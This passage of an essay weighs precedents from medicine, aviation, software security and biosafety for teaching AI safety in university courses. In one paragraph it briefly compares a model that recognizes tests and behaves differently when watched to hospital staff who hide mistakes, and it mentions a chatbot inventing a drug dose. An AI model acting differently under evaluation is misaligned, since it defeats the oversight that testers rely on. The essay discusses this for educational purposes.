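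Kroll and colleagues reply that AI systems are not so novel and older machines surprised their designers too. On one space shuttle mission, a crack turned one kind of electronic component into another, and the control modules interpreted the same sensors differently. *AI Safety for Everyone* finds that research on resisting attacks and keeping systems within set limits has close parallels in traditional safety engineering. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, a leading researcher in system safety, to argue for looking beyond the model to the organizations and people around it. These arguments show that the older methods are relevant, but not that they are enough against an opponent who adapts.

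Medicine may be a better comparison than a chemical plant in one respect, because residents and surgeons have goals and can hide mistakes or behave differently when watched. Hospitals have used anonymous surveys, hidden observers and reviews of patients' records so that they don't have to rely on what staff say openly. Anyone who tests a model has a similar problem if the model can recognize a test. But a resident who hides an error can't try 1,000 approaches overnight, as a model might. A course should therefore teach hazard analysis alongside practice in attacking a system, and should be much more cautious with the failure rates used in layer of protection analysis (LOPA).

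### The precedents may not have reduced harm

If safety teaching hasn't made patients or workers safer, there is little reason to copy it. Researchers have very little evidence that general safety courses reduce harm, and the wider record in medicine is mixed. *Patient safety in community-based teaching hospitals* (Fried, 2011) reports that five years after *To Err Is Human*, some surgical complications had become rarer, but pressure ulcers and blood clots after surgery had become more common. *Five Years After To Err Is Human* (Leape and Berwick, 2005) called progress slow.

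Later results are more encouraging. *Could a focus on care process put care back into the US health system?* (2025) cites a study in which rates of adverse events fell significantly between 2010 and 2019 among US patients who had heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia or major surgery. In an earlier effort, 103 intensive care units used a checklist, specific procedures and lessons on teamwork to cut bloodstream infections from an average of 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use. But hospitals also changed their records, procedures and incentives in these years, so these improvements are weak evidence of what medical schools achieved.

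Leape and Berwick also thought that *To Err Is Human* had "changed the conversation" by directing attention to systems. Teaching may have helped in a similar way, since staff who understand why a checklist exists are probably more willing to use it. However, nobody has measured how much teaching contributed.

This is the hardest of the seven objections to answer. It means nobody can promise that a required course will make AI safer. But it doesn't weaken the evidence about how programs came to teach safety, which is what a department needs if it has already decided the subject is worth teaching.

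### Aviation, software security and biosafety

Aviation is probably a better model for learning from accidents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers are already studying how aviation and nuclear power report and investigate incidents so that they can design something similar for AI. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a system on the 737 MAX was safe because it had worked on a military tanker. The system differed in important ways that nobody told the pilots about, and fatal crashes followed. A machine learning team makes a similar mistake when it relies on tests of a model done in a different setting. But pilots need licenses and regulators certify aircraft, so aviation can impose safety rules without going through universities. This makes it a less useful guide to changing degrees in a field without licenses.

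Software security is the closest match in content. It deals with attackers and changing technology, and students learn it in the same departments as machine learning. ABET already requires every computing degree it accredits to cover security, so the field is also a precedent for adoption. McKerchar thinks security fundamentals from the past three decades still decide the outcome of incidents like those of 2026, which suggests that much of what students learn will last. However, *AI Security Literacy* (2026) notes that NICE, a cybersecurity education framework, predates threats specific to AI. It also finds that people propose frameworks for teaching AI security first and validate them later, if at all. Security courses focus on deliberate attacks, so they may not cover failures such as a pharmacy chatbot making up a dose in reply to an ordinary question. A department should borrow their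 exercises but would still need to teach hazard analysis.

In biosafety, which covers work with dangerous organisms, researchers generally have to train before they can work in a laboratory that handles more dangerous material. A university could similarly require training before students run powerful models without their usual safeguards. Anthropic has moved in this direction since its 2026 incidents by setting requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists audits, standard documentation and redundant defenses among the tools of biosafety and nuclear safety, but warns that such practices can be difficult to transfer to AI. Access to AI is also harder to control, because a student can download an open model at home but can't easily obtain a dangerous virus. Biosafety is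 therefore a promising precedent for university research groups that work with restricted models, but a much weaker one for ordinary courses.
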